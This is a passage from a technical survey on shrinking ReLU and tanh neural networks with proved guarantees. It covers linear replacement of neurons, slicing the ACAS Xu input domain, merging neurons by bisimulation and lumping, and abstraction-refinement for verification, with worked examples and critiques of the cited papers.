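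### Replacing a ReLU with the best straight line

When the error does reach the output, the engineer can at least choose the linear function that keeps it smallest. Suppose the pre-activation x lies between lb and ub, with lb < 0 < ub. A straight line from (lb, 0) to (ub, ub) is never below the ReLU, and the gap between them is widest at x = 0, where it is −lb·ub/(ub − lb). Lowering the line by half that gap gives

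ℓ(x) = ub/(ub − lb) · x + (−lb·ub)/(2(ub − lb)).

This line is too high at 0 and too low at both ends by the same amount, −lb·ub/(2(ub − lb)), which is its maximum error. No other line does better, because any change of slope or height makes the error worse at one of the three points. The error is small when either bound is close to 0. For example, it is about 0.005 when lb = −0.01 and ub = 1.

For h3, the pre-activation x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the best line is 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.25, with a local error of at most 0.25. In the reduced network y = h1 + 3h3, h3 has a weight of 3, so the output error is at most 0.75. Replacing h3 with this line gives y = 2.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.75, with no hidden neurons left. The error reaches its bound at (1, 0), where the output is 3.25 instead of 4, and at (0, 0), where it is 0.75 instead of 0. Deleting h3 instead causes an error of up to 3.

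A classifier can change more labels with the straight line than with deletion, even though the line's maximum error is only a quarter as large. When the second class has the score 2x2, deleting h3 never changes the label. The straight-line version picks the first class when x1 > x2 − 0.3 instead of x1 > x2, which changes the label on about a quarter of the domain. At (0.5, 0.6), for example, the original scores are 1.1 and 1.2, but the straight-line version gives 1.7 and 1.2.

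### Whether the errors add

An engineer who replaces many neurons needs a bound on the combined effect of the replacements. Lahav and Katz prove that if earlier replacements have shifted a neuron's input by at most e_in, and replacing the neuron itself contributes at most e_v, then its output is off by at most e_in + e_v, from which they conclude that errors add up but do not compound.

The lemma is correct for a single neuron. The slope of the best line, ub/(ub − lb), is less than 1, so the line never enlarges an incoming error. But the weights between neurons can. Suppose an engineer replaces two neurons in successive layers, each with a local error of 0.01, and the weight from the first to the second is 50. The first error reaches the second neuron as 0.5, so the second neuron's output may be off by 0.51, far more than 0.02, the sum of the local errors. The lemma holds only if e_in is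 the error after multiplication by the weights. The paper's appendix calculates it that way at every layer, so the bound can grow very quickly in a deep network.

The appendix also counts some errors twice. An incoming error e passes through a line ax + b as ae, but the appendix adds ae + b. For the best line, b equals the neuron's own maximum error, which the calculation includes separately. For h3, the formula gives an output bound of 1.5 instead of 0.75. Bounds computed this way are still valid but may be up to twice as large as necessary.

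### Neurons that are redundant only one at a time

Even neurons that are each exactly redundant cannot always be removed together. Let a and b be two neurons that both compute ReLU(x1 − x2), and let the rest of the network compute ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a), which is the larger of the two. Deleting either neuron leaves the output unchanged, because the other has the same value. Deleting both makes the output always 0, even at (1, 0), where the original network gives 1. A verifier that checks a and b separately will correctly return UNSAT for each, but an engineer cannot safely delete both on the basis of those results.

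Trained networks contain backups like these. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research that found several interchangeable pathways producing the same answer in the language model Llama-2 7B.

One safe approach is to delete a single neuron and repeat the queries on the smaller network, but this requires more long verifier runs after every deletion. Lahav and Katz used a faster, greedy method in their main experiment. They first verified each neuron separately to list candidates for removal. Then they removed the candidates one by one, running random inputs through the network each time and keeping a removal only if no input changed class. Finally, they ran one query to check all the removals together. In the example, the random inputs would almost certainly reveal that a and b cannot both be removed. If they miss a conflict, the final query still prevents a false guarantee, but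 the engineer has no proof for the set.

The result depends on the order in which the engineer tries removing neurons, since removing one may make several others indispensable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that, in a similar search, a set that cannot shrink further may not be the smallest possible.

### Small gains over the whole domain

Lahav and Katz first run the tests that need the least computation: MILP bounds, with a limit of 10 seconds per problem, then random inputs, then Marabou queries, with a limit of four hours each. If the MILP solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but looser bound. Replacing a ReLU with a straight line needs no query, because the error follows from the bounds. The engineer starts with the replacements that have the smallest errors and recalculates the output bound as she goes, until it reaches her limit.

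They tested removing stable neurons and straight-line replacement on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, over the whole input domain. Each row below includes the removals in the rows above it, except that the last three rows are alternatives to one another, with different limits on the local error.

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Increase over first row | Bound on output error |
|---|---|---|---|
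| Stably inactive | 4% | – | 0 |
| Also stably active | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Also local error up to 0.0001 | 4.2% | 5.3% | 0.02 |
| Also local error up to 0.001 | 4.6% | 13.6% | 2.64 |
| Also local error up to 0.01 | 4.9% | 21.5% | 525.1 |

The first row shows the result of NNSimplify's method of deleting dead neurons. The loosest limit removes only about two more neurons per network than exact removal, but it raises the bound on the output error from 0 to 525.1. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the scores in the original table have a standard deviation of about 18. If the bounds are in the same units, a bound of 525.1 is too loose to be useful. Even 2.64 may be too much, because the two best scores are close together in many situations and an error of that size could change the advice.

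Lahav and Katz prefer the limit of 0.001 and say that their output bounds are far from tight. The calculation assumes that every error takes its worst value at once and that none cancel, which is unlikely on any real input. The true errors may therefore be much smaller, but the proof does not show this.

### Making neurons redundant by splitting the domain

A neuron that switches somewhere in a large domain may be stable in most parts of it. Lahav and Katz therefore cut the domain into slices and make a separate copy of the network for each slice. They reduce each copy using only the inputs in its slice. At run time, a program finds the slice that contains the input and evaluates that slice's network.

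In the running example, cutting both inputs at 0.5 gives four quadrants.

| x1 | x2 | State of h3 | Network in the quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | always off | x1 + x2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | always on | 4x1 − 2x2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | switches | x1 + x2 + 3h3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | switches | x1 + x2 + 3h3 |

In two of the four quadrants, the network is exactly linear. In the other two, x1 − x2 now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so replacing h3 with the best line causes an output error of at most 0.375, half the previous maximum.

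Cutting the domain along a grid doesn't always make every neuron stable, however small the slices, although Lahav and Katz write that sufficiently small slices do. The line x1 = x2, where h3 switches, runs through the diagonal squares at any size. After three rounds of halving, there are 64 squares, and h3 still switches in 8 of them. But these squares make up a shrinking share of the domain, and the error from the best line halves with each round, to about 0.09 after three. If the engineer accepts that error, she gets a linear formula for every slice, but the output may then jump at the border between two slices, which doesn't happen if each reduction is exact.

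A collection of linear formulas with proved error bounds can itself be used as an approximation of a network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which such formulas are given. Verifiers must prove that a network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway stays within a stated margin of a set of linear models, each valid in its own region.

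### What slicing achieved on ACAS Xu

Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight equal parts, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 slices. They computed MILP bounds for all the slices and found that on average 67.3% of neurons were stable within a slice, compared with about 4% over the whole domain. They then ran the remaining steps on 50 randomly chosen slices. In these, they removed an average of 82.5% of neurons, including 70.2% that were stable and 12.3% that could be removed without changing the label. The verifier ran out of time on another 7.2%.

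The faster steps classified most of the neurons in this sample. The MILP bounds proved 68.5% of all neurons stable. Testing 100,000 random inputs in each slice then showed that another 26.4% were unstable, which left about 15 neurons per slice for Marabou. Marabou proved only another 1.7% of all neurons stable. An engineer who wants exact reductions could therefore skip this step, the slowest, and lose very little, but label-preserving removal depends on the verifier.

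Lahav and Katz report that the greedy method for joint removal succeeded in 75% of the slices, where it removed an additional 24.6% of neurons, and that the other slices had about as many candidates for removal. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall average of 12.3%, since 75% of 24.6% is about 18.5%. The share of neurons removed without changing the label is therefore less certain than the share of stable neurons, which was nearly the same in the sample as in the full set of slices.

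The paper's introduction gives another figure, a reduction of "up to 71%" in network size. This cannot be the maximum for this experiment, because the average was 82.5% and some slices lost all their hidden neurons. In another slice, only 58% were removable. Such variation is expected if the network behaves almost linearly in some situations and in complicated ways in others.

The paper also describes the small networks as together equivalent to the original, which is true if the engineer removes only stable or forward-redundant neurons. Label-preserving removals may change the scores. This matters when several aircraft are nearby, because ACAS Xu then combines the scores for each aircraft before choosing a manoeuvre. Two networks that give the same advice about every single aircraft can therefore give different advice about a group.

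### What the slices cost

Slicing makes each evaluation faster but takes much more memory. A fully linear slice of an ACAS Xu network needs only 25 weights and 5 constants, so evaluating it takes 25 multiplications instead of about 13,000. But 32,768 such slices contain nearly a million numbers, or about 3.9 MB at four bytes each, while Boniol and colleagues put the original network at 53 KB. Slicing all 45 networks would take about 177 MB. The networks' designers had aimed for less than 120 MB so that the system could run on older avionics. These totals are a best case because they assume every slice is fully linear, whereas the average slice in the sample kept about 50 hidden neurons.

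The designers had already split the problem once, replacing a single large network with the 45 small ones. The large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, and the split removed that delay without increasing the total size. The split saved memory because they trained each small network from scratch on its own part of the table. However, there is no proof that the small networks agree with the large one. Lahav and Katz's slices do come with proofs that they agree with the original network, but each slice starts as a full copy of it.

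Better cuts might reduce the number of slices. Lahav and Katz cut every input equally finely, although some inputs probably matter much more than others. Boniol and colleagues found that the time until loss of vertical separation has little influence on the advice, and doubt it was a good input for the designers to split on. *Network Simplification*, Lahav and Katz's slides for their work, lists smarter slicing and a compressed way to store the slices as future research.

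The proofs also take a lot of computation. At 15 neurons per slice, the stability step alone would require about 500,000 Marabou queries for one network, each with a four-hour limit. Many machines can share this work, but Lahav and Katz ran the queries for only 50 slices. Newer tools can avoid some of the repeated work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) has Marabou record combinations of neuron states that it has proved impossible in a region. These remain impossible in every part of the region, so Marabou can reuse them after a split. In 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, this cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

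This effort may save some work later, because the networks for the slices should be easier to verify than the original. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) reduces networks before verifying them, and reports up to 95 times fewer ReLU neurons.

The number of inputs is a harder limit. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 slices for ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for a digit classifier with 784 pixels. Lahav and Katz do not expect the method to work well for image recognition. They suggest slicing at a narrow middle layer instead. The original early layers would run first, and their output would determine which reduced network to use for the rest. They have not tested this, and it would leave the early layers at full size. The middle layer would also have to be very narrow, since halving the range of 20 neurons once gives more than a million slices.

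## Merging neurons that compute the same value

Two neurons in a layer always have the same value if they have the same activation function, bias and incoming weights. An engineer can delete one and add its outgoing weights to those of the other. The smaller network is equivalent to the original on all inputs, which is the strongest of the four guarantees. This method doesn't need a solver or a verifier, which most of the methods described so far use to prove something about a neuron over a domain.

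### Grouping neurons by their summed weights

Two neurons can also compute the same value when their weights differ. Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, gives an example with two neurons in the second hidden layer. One has weights 1 and 3 on two neurons in the first hidden layer, and the other has weights 2 and 2 on the same two. If those first-layer neurons always have the same value v, both second-layer neurons receive 4v, one as v + 3v and the other as 2v + 2v.

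Prabhakar generalises this with a bisimulation, a term from the theory of interacting programs for a relation between systems that match at every step. For a neural network, it divides the neurons of each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group only if they meet three conditions:

- They have the same activation function.
- They have the same bias.
- For every group in the previous layer, the sum of their incoming weights from that group is the same.

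Each input and output stays in its own group. The quotient network has one neuron for each group, with the group's activation function, bias and summed incoming weights. In the example, one neuron replaces the first-layer pair, another replaces the second-layer pair, and the weight between them is 4.

The proof that the quotient network is equivalent to the original goes through the layers by induction. The claim is that neurons in the same group have the same value for every input. This is true of the input layer, where each group has one member. Now suppose that it is true of some layer, and write v_S for the common value in group S of that layer. Let W(s,t) be the weight from neuron s to a neuron t in the next layer, and W(S,t) the sum of the weights from all of S to t. The pre-activation of t is

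b(t) + Σ_S Σ_{s in S} W(s,t)·v_S = b(t) + Σ_S W(S,t)·v_S.

If t and t′ are in the same group, they have the same bias and the same sums W(S,t), so their pre-activations are equal. They also have the same activation function, so their values are equal, which proves the claim for the next layer. Each quotient neuron also computes the right-hand side, so its value is the common value of its group, and the two networks have the same outputs.

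This proof does not depend on the input domain or on ReLU, so it also covers networks with other activation functions.

### Finding the largest groups

Prabhakar's algorithm starts with groups that are too large and splits them until they meet the conditions:

1. Put each input and each output in its own group, and all the neurons of each hidden layer in one group.
2. Split each hidden layer's group by activation function and bias.
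3. Find a group T whose members have different summed weights from some group S in the previous layer. Split T so that neurons with equal sums stay together.
4. Repeat step 3 until there is no such group, then build the quotient network.

The algorithm never separates two neurons that some bisimulation groups together. Suppose a bisimulation puts t and t′ in the same group, and the algorithm has not yet split any of that bisimulation's groups. Each of the algorithm's groups S is then a union of the bisimulation's groups. The sums for t and t′ are equal over each of those groups, so they are equal over S, and step 3 does not separate t from t′. The final groups are therefore as large as possible, and the quotient is the smallest that any bisimulation can give.

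Each split adds at least one group, so there are at most n̂ splits, where n̂ is the number of neurons in the final network. Finding a group to split takes time proportional to the number of connections, m, and sorting its neurons takes time proportional to n log n for n neurons. The total is O(n̂(m + n log n)). For an ACAS Xu network, with about 300 neurons and 13,000 connections, this is around five million steps, which a laptop completes in well under a second.

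Unlike step 1 above, Prabhakar's pseudocode puts all the inputs in one group, so the equivalence covers only inputs whose coordinates are all equal. In the running example, this version would merge h3 and h4 because the incoming weights of each sum to 0. Starting with each input in its own group avoids this problem.

With separate inputs, the algorithm finds nothing to merge in the running example. The incoming weights of h3 are 1 and −1, and those of h4 are 2 and −2, so the algorithm puts h3 and h4 in different groups even though h4 is always 2h3.

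### Merging proportional neurons

Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping*, add a rule that finds this match. Lumping shrinks a Markov chain by combining states that behave alike. A Markov chain is a model of a system that moves at random between states. They observe that Prabhakar's bisimulation is the same as a known form of lumping, then relax it to include proportional neurons.

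Suppose the bias and incoming weights of neuron t are all c times those of neuron s, with c greater than 0. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), the value of t is always c times that of s. The engineer can multiply the outgoing weights of t by c, add them to those of s, and delete t. With c = 2, this merges h4 into h3 and gives y = h1 + 5h2 + 3h3, as before. The rule also works for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, but not for curved activation functions such as tanh.

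The factor c must be positive. For example, the weights of g = ReLU(x2 − x1) are −1 times those of h3, but the two neurons are never active at the same time, so neither can replace the other.

*Compressing neural networks via formal methods* (Ressi, Romanello and colleagues, 2024) gives fuller proofs and pseudocode, but its definition fails when applied to several layers at once. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(2x) be in one layer, and s = ReLU(p) and t = ReLU(q) in the next. The definition groups p with q, then compares the plain sums of the weights that s and t receive from that group. Both sums are 1, so it treats s and t as equal, although t is twice s for every positive x. Merging neurons in one layer and updating the weights before comparing neurons in the next layer avoids this mistake, because t becomes ReLU(2p) once q is removed, and the comparison then includes the factor of 2.

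The pseudocode also calculates c from the ratio of the two biases. For h3 and h4 that ratio is 0/0, so an implementation should calculate c from a non-zero weight instead. The algorithm compares neurons in pairs, so by Ressi and colleagues' count the time for a layer grows with the square of its width, although they state that the algorithm runs in linear time. It would be faster to rescale each neuron so that its first non-zero weight is 1 or −1 and then sort the neurons, which places proportional ones next to each other.

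### Tests on layers with overwritten weights

LEO, the algorithm of Serra and colleagues, removes a stably active neuron if its incoming weights are a linear combination of those of other stably active neurons. Doing the same with neurons that switch between active and inactive can change the network's output, because ReLU(y1 + y2) equals ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2) only when y1 and y2 do not have opposite signs. For example, if y1 = 1 and y2 = −1, the first expression is 0 and the second is 1.

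Both papers test these linear combinations experimentally, but neither searches a trained network for proportional neurons. In the 2024 experiments, Ressi and colleagues took a layer of 128 neurons in each of three small networks: a digit classifier, an autoencoder for digits and a network that predicts whether a house costs more than the median. They kept the weights of some neurons, often 16 or 32, and overwrote the rest with random linear combinations of the kept weights. Then they froze the layer, retrained the other layers to recover the accuracy, and removed the overwritten neurons.

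When the team forced all the layer's weights to be positive, removing the overwritten neurons shrank the autoencoder from 205,856 parameters to 116,144 without changing the output. But with positive weights and non-negative inputs, the neurons in effect never switch off, so this result confirms the rule for stably active neurons. They acknowledge that the layer also loses the non-linearity that made it useful.

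They then added random errors to the positive combinations. Errors of up to 5% of the average weight did little damage to the autoencoder. When they allowed both positive and negative weights, as in any normally trained layer, performance fell quickly in all three networks. In the 2022 experiments on a digit classifier, performance fell faster when each removed neuron depended on four others rather than two.

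### Merging neurons that nearly match

Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which the biases and summed weights within a group may differ by up to a tolerance δ. The quotient network takes each bias and summed weight from one of the group's members. Its output no longer exactly matches the original network's, but Prabhakar derives a bound on the difference.

Let e_(i−1) be the largest difference, in layer i − 1, between the value of an original neuron and that of the merged neuron replacing it. Suppose that each layer has at most n neurons in at most g groups, that no weight is larger than w in absolute value, and that no neuron's value exceeds V in either network. Three errors can then reach a neuron in layer i:

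- Each of its n inputs may be wrong by e_(i−1), and the weights multiply this by up to w, which adds up to nw·e_(i−1).
- The summed weight from each of the g groups may be wrong by δ, and each multiplies a value of up to V, which adds up to gVδ.
- The bias may be wrong by δ.

ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the error in layer i is at most a·e_(i−1) + b, where a = nw and b = (gV + 1)δ. Prabhakar's proof doubles the inherited error, because two neurons that are each within e of the same merged neuron may be 2e apart. This gives

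e_i = 2a·e_(i−1) + b.

The input layer has no error, so e_0 = 0, e_1 = b, e_2 = 2ab + b, and after k layers

e_k = b(1 + 2a + (2a)² + … + (2a)^(k−1)) = b((2a)^k − 1)/(2a − 1).

The published theorem misprints the (2a)^k in this formula as (2/a)^k, a serious mistake because for large a it would make the error seem to shrink with depth. The factor of 2 is also unnecessary because the three errors above depend only on the distance between each original neuron and its merged replacement, so a can replace 2a throughout.

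Even with that improvement, the bound grows too fast to be useful for a deep network. For example, in a network with layers of 50 neurons, weights of at most 0.5 and hidden values of at most 1, merging one pair in each layer with δ = 0.001 gives a = 25, g = 49 and b = 0.05.

| Layers after the input | Bound with 2a | Bound with a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 128 | 33 |
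| 4 | 6,378 | 814 |
| 7 | 797 million | 12.7 million |

An ACAS Xu network has seven layers after the input. In this example, the weighted sum at the output always lies between −25 and 25, so the two networks cannot differ by more than about 50. Prabhakar's bound is already larger than that by the third layer. δ would have to be about 10⁻¹³ to bring the seven-layer bound down to 0.1, which is far smaller than the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit weights of this size. As with Lahav and Katz's bounds, the true error is probably much smaller than the bound, but Prabhakar reports no experiments that show how much smaller.

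### Why there is no single smallest approximate quotient

Unlike exact equality, closeness is not transitive, so p can be close to q and q close to r without p being close to r. Suppose three neurons have a single input, no bias and incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ is 0.2. The engineer can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by more than δ. Prabhakar uses an example of this form to show that there may be no approximate grouping that contains all the others.

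Here both choices leave two neurons, but in other cases a poor choice can leave a larger network. If a fourth neuron has weight 1.4, merging the middle pair first leaves three neurons, while merging the two lowest weights and the two highest leaves two. Choices in one layer also affect the next. Suppose two later neurons differ by 0.2 in their summed weights from group A and by another 0.2 from group B. They are close enough to merge while A and B are separate, but if the engineer combines A and B, the difference becomes 0.4, which is too large.

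Choosing which neurons to merge is computationally hard even in a very simple network. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies networks with one hidden layer and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The problem is to decide whether changing each weight and bias by at most ε can produce a network reducible to r neurons with no further change in output. With one input, each hidden neuron has one incoming weight and one bias, which together give a point in the plane. Neurons can be made identical if their points fit in a square with sides of 2ε. Minimising the number of neurons therefore includes the problem of covering points with as few squares as possible, and Farrugia-Roberts proves that the decision problem is NP-complete.

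This is a worst-case result, and networks that arise in practice may be much easier. Farrugia-Roberts also gives a greedy method whose running time grows at most with the square of the number of neurons. It may miss the smallest network, but any reduction it finds is valid.

### Every exact redundancy in a small tanh network

For exact reduction of these tanh networks, the answer is complete. The output has the form d + Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), where aᵢ is a neuron's outgoing weight, bᵢ its incoming weight and cᵢ its bias. In 1992 Sussmann proved that some smaller network computes the same function only if at least one of these conditions holds:

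- A neuron's outgoing weight is 0, so it contributes nothing.
- A neuron's incoming weight is 0, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so one can take over the other's outgoing weight.
- Two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and biases. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one can replace the other after a change of sign.

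Farrugia-Roberts turns this list into an algorithm. The algorithm folds constant neurons into the output bias, sorts the rest so that equal or opposite neurons are next to each other, merges them, and deletes any merged neuron whose outgoing weight is 0. It takes O(h log h) time for h hidden neurons and produces the smallest possible network that computes the same function.

The smallest bisimulation quotient can be larger than the smallest network that computes the same function. For example, 2tanh(x + 1) + 3tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(x + 1) is always 0, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, so it needs no hidden neurons. Prabhakar's algorithm merges the first and third neurons but keeps the second, because it does not use this identity or check whether outgoing weights cancel.

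Reducing two networks also makes it possible to check whether they compute the same function. In the companion paper *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) puts the neurons that remain after reduction into a standard order with standard signs. Two tanh networks of this kind are equivalent exactly when this procedure turns them into the same network, so comparing them takes no search over inputs. The paper also proves that the weights of a network with a redundant neuron can be changed continuously to any equivalent setting without changing the network's function along the way. If at least half the neurons are redundant, seven straight steps are enough.

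### What weight comparison misses in ReLU networks

ReLU networks have more kinds of redundancy. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer never changes the network's function, and neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither change removes a neuron. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, prove that these are the only changes that preserve the function of every network whose layers never get wider from input to output. An exact method for shrinking such a network must therefore rely on specific properties of its weights.

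Their proof uses the fact that the output of a ReLU network is linear except along the boundaries where neurons switch on or off, which appear as folds in its graph. First-layer folds are straight, while later ones can bend where they cross an earlier fold. Phuong and Lampert construct networks whose folds cross often enough to show which layer each came from, which makes it possible to recover all the weights up to order and scale. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks that agree on a domain must have the same weights, again up to order and scale.

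Folds also help to explain when a neuron is removable. A stably inactive neuron has no fold in the domain, and proportional neurons fold in the same place. So do mirror-image neurons such as h3 and g, and these allow a reduction that the lumping rule misses. The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) is simply z, so a mirror-image pair can supply a linear function. Two pairs may supply the same one. From an identity in Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, it follows that

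ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1.

A layer that contains all four of these neurons can lose one without changing the network's output on any input, although none of the four is a positive multiple of another. This is a counterexample to Ressi and colleagues' claim that no condition looser than proportionality can preserve the output on all inputs.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that for one hidden layer this identity is the only source of redundancy beyond the simple deletions and merges. The identity can make two equivalent networks look unrelated. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6 is the same function as ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10. Someone who tried to match their neurons one by one would wrongly conclude that they compute different functions.

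With more hidden layers, redundancy can also extend across layers. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) uses two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) uses one, but both equal 0 when x < 0, x when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 when x > 1. Comparing neurons within a layer cannot detect this kind of redundancy, or the forward-redundant neurons of Lahav and Katz, whose effect disappears in a later layer.

Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete set of rules for such cases by translating networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Apart from some degenerate cases, two networks give the same output for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a finite number of rewriting steps turns one network's formula into the other's. However, the theorem does not limit the number of steps, so it does not provide a fast way to find the smallest network.

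### How often trained networks contain exact matches

Exact matches are probably very rare in networks trained in the ordinary way. If someone picked the weights of a tanh network at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact redundancy would be 0. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour simpler solutions. But two neurons in the first layer of a digit classifier are proportional only if all 784 pairs of weights and the pair of biases have the same ratio.

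The little evidence from trained networks is consistent with this, since LEO found no stably active neurons to merge in its digit classifiers. None of the work described here reports a search for proportional pairs among neurons that switch. Prabhakar expects that many networks have no exact quotient much smaller than the original, and introduces the tolerance δ for this reason.

Rounding also destroys some matches. If one neuron's weights should be exactly three times another's, storing them as 32-bit numbers usually changes a few of them slightly, and the exact test then fails. Ratios that are powers of two, such as the ratio of 2 between h3 and h4, normally survive. An engineer can allow for rounding with a small tolerance, but the guarantee is then approximate.

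Near matches seem to be more common than exact ones. Farrugia-Roberts cites a 2021 study by Casper and colleagues, who found many neurons with weak or correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove or merge them with little effect on measured performance.

Exact matches are more likely in networks whose weights can take only a few values. Ressi and colleagues suggest combining lumping with quantisation, which stores weights at low precision. If each weight must be −1, 0 or 1, a neuron with five inputs has only 243 possible sets of weights, so some neurons in a layer of 300 must share the same weights, although their biases may still differ. With 50 inputs there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sets, so repeats are no longer guaranteed.

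Copying neurons to widen a network also creates neurons that compute exactly the same value. Merging the copies straight away restores the original size, but further training tends to make copies with different outgoing weights compute different values.

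## Smaller networks that bound the original, refined when too coarse

Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so some researchers merge neurons that differ and control the direction of the resulting error. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds a limit c. She can build a smaller network whose output is at least as high as the original's for every input in the domain. If a verifier proves that the smaller network's output stays at or below c, then the original's does too. This holds even if the smaller network's output is much higher than the original's.

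Researchers call the smaller network an abstract network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives rules for building one from a ReLU network by merging neurons, and a procedure for undoing merges when the abstract network is too coarse to settle whether the original has the property being checked.

### Merging so that the output can only rise

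After the exact reductions, the running example is y = h1 + 3h3, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Both outgoing weights are positive, so raising either neuron's value raises y. To merge the two neurons, the engineer takes the larger incoming weight from each input and adds the outgoing weights. The weights from x1 are 1 and 1, and those from x2 are 1 and −1, so the merged neuron is ReLU(x1 + x2). Its outgoing weight is 1 + 3 = 4, which gives the abstract network 4·ReLU(x1 + x2).

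To see why the merged network's output never falls below the original's, let aₚ and bₚ be the two neurons' weights on some value vₚ from the previous layer. If vₚ is not negative, max(aₚ, bₚ)·vₚ is at least as large as both aₚvₚ and bₚvₚ. Summing over p, the merged neuron's pre-activation is at least as large as that of either original, and ReLU preserves this order. Let m be the merged neuron's value, and let c₁ and c₂ be the original outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer. That neuron receives (c₁ + c₂)m = c₁m + c₂m, so the merge has the same effect as raising both original neurons to m, which can only raise the output.

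For neurons that lower the output when their values rise, the engineer takes the smaller of the incoming weights. The merged value is then no larger than either original value, so merging can again only raise the output. She treats biases the same way.

In a deeper network, one neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. The engineer first works backwards from the output, splitting each such neuron into copies with the same incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights between them. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with three outgoing weights. Two of them, 2 and −1, lead to neurons that raise the output, and the third, 4, leads to a neuron that lowers it. Only the weight of 2 has the effect of raising the output, so one copy gets that weight and the other gets −1 and 4.

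Elboher and colleagues also separate positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so they would need three copies here. Their splitting can multiply the number of hidden neurons by four, while that of Liu and colleagues at most doubles it. The extra separation is unnecessary because, once the copies are sorted by their effect on the output, two neurons of the same class never have outgoing weights of opposite signs to the same later neuron. Splitting doesn't change the network's function, and afterwards the engineer can merge any neurons of the same class within a layer. If she merges as many as possible, Elboher and colleagues' scheme leaves at most four neurons per layer.

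The proof above holds only if the incoming values are non-negative. ReLU outputs always are, but a network's inputs may not be. At (0, −1), for example, the original network outputs 3 and the abstract one outputs 0, so the bound fails. Elboher and colleagues state their guarantee for every input and omit the proof, but they rely on non-negative values when explaining an example. Some ACAS Xu inputs are angles, which can be negative. An engineer who merges neurons in the first layer should therefore shift each input so that its lowest value is 0, and adjust the biases to compensate.

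### Undoing merges when the answer is wrong

The full procedure is a version of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a long-established technique for verifying hand-written systems:

1. Merge neurons to build an abstract network.
2. Ask the verifier for an input that takes the abstract network's output above c. If it returns UNSAT, the original network never exceeds c.
3. If it returns SAT, run the input through the original network. If that output is also above c, the input is a real violation.
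4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Undo one or more merges and return to step 2.

The refinement in step 4 undoes at least one merge each time it runs. There are only finitely many merges, so the procedure ends as long as the verifier finishes each query.

In the running example, 4·ReLU(x1 + x2) reaches its maximum of 8 at (1, 1), so a single hidden neuron is enough to prove that y ≤ 9. If the engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 6, the verifier may return (1, 1) as a counterexample. The original network gives only 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious and she undoes the merge. The original's maximum is 4, at (1, 0), so the next query returns UNSAT and proves that y ≤ 6, but trying the abstract network first only made the proof slower.

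Suppose she asks whether y ≤ 3, which is false. If the verifier returns (1, 0), both networks give 4, so she has found a real violation without any refinement. If it returns (1, 1) instead, she needs another round. The running time therefore depends partly on which counterexample the verifier finds.

An abstract network of this kind gives only an upper bound on the original's output, so it cannot replace the original in use. At (1, 1), it outputs 8 where the original outputs 2. For a lower bound, the engineer has to swap the maximum and minimum in the merging rule, which gives a different abstract network, 4·ReLU(x1 − x2).

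The abstraction depends even more on the question when a network has several outputs, because the method needs a single number to bound. To check whether output y2 can exceed y1 or y3, Elboher and colleagues add the neurons ReLU(y2 − y1) and ReLU(y2 − y3) and make their sum the new output. This sum is positive exactly when y2 exceeds at least one of the other two. It also determines which earlier neurons count as raising the output, and therefore which ones can merge. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) object in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* that nobody can extract the abstract network afterwards and use it to verify a different property.

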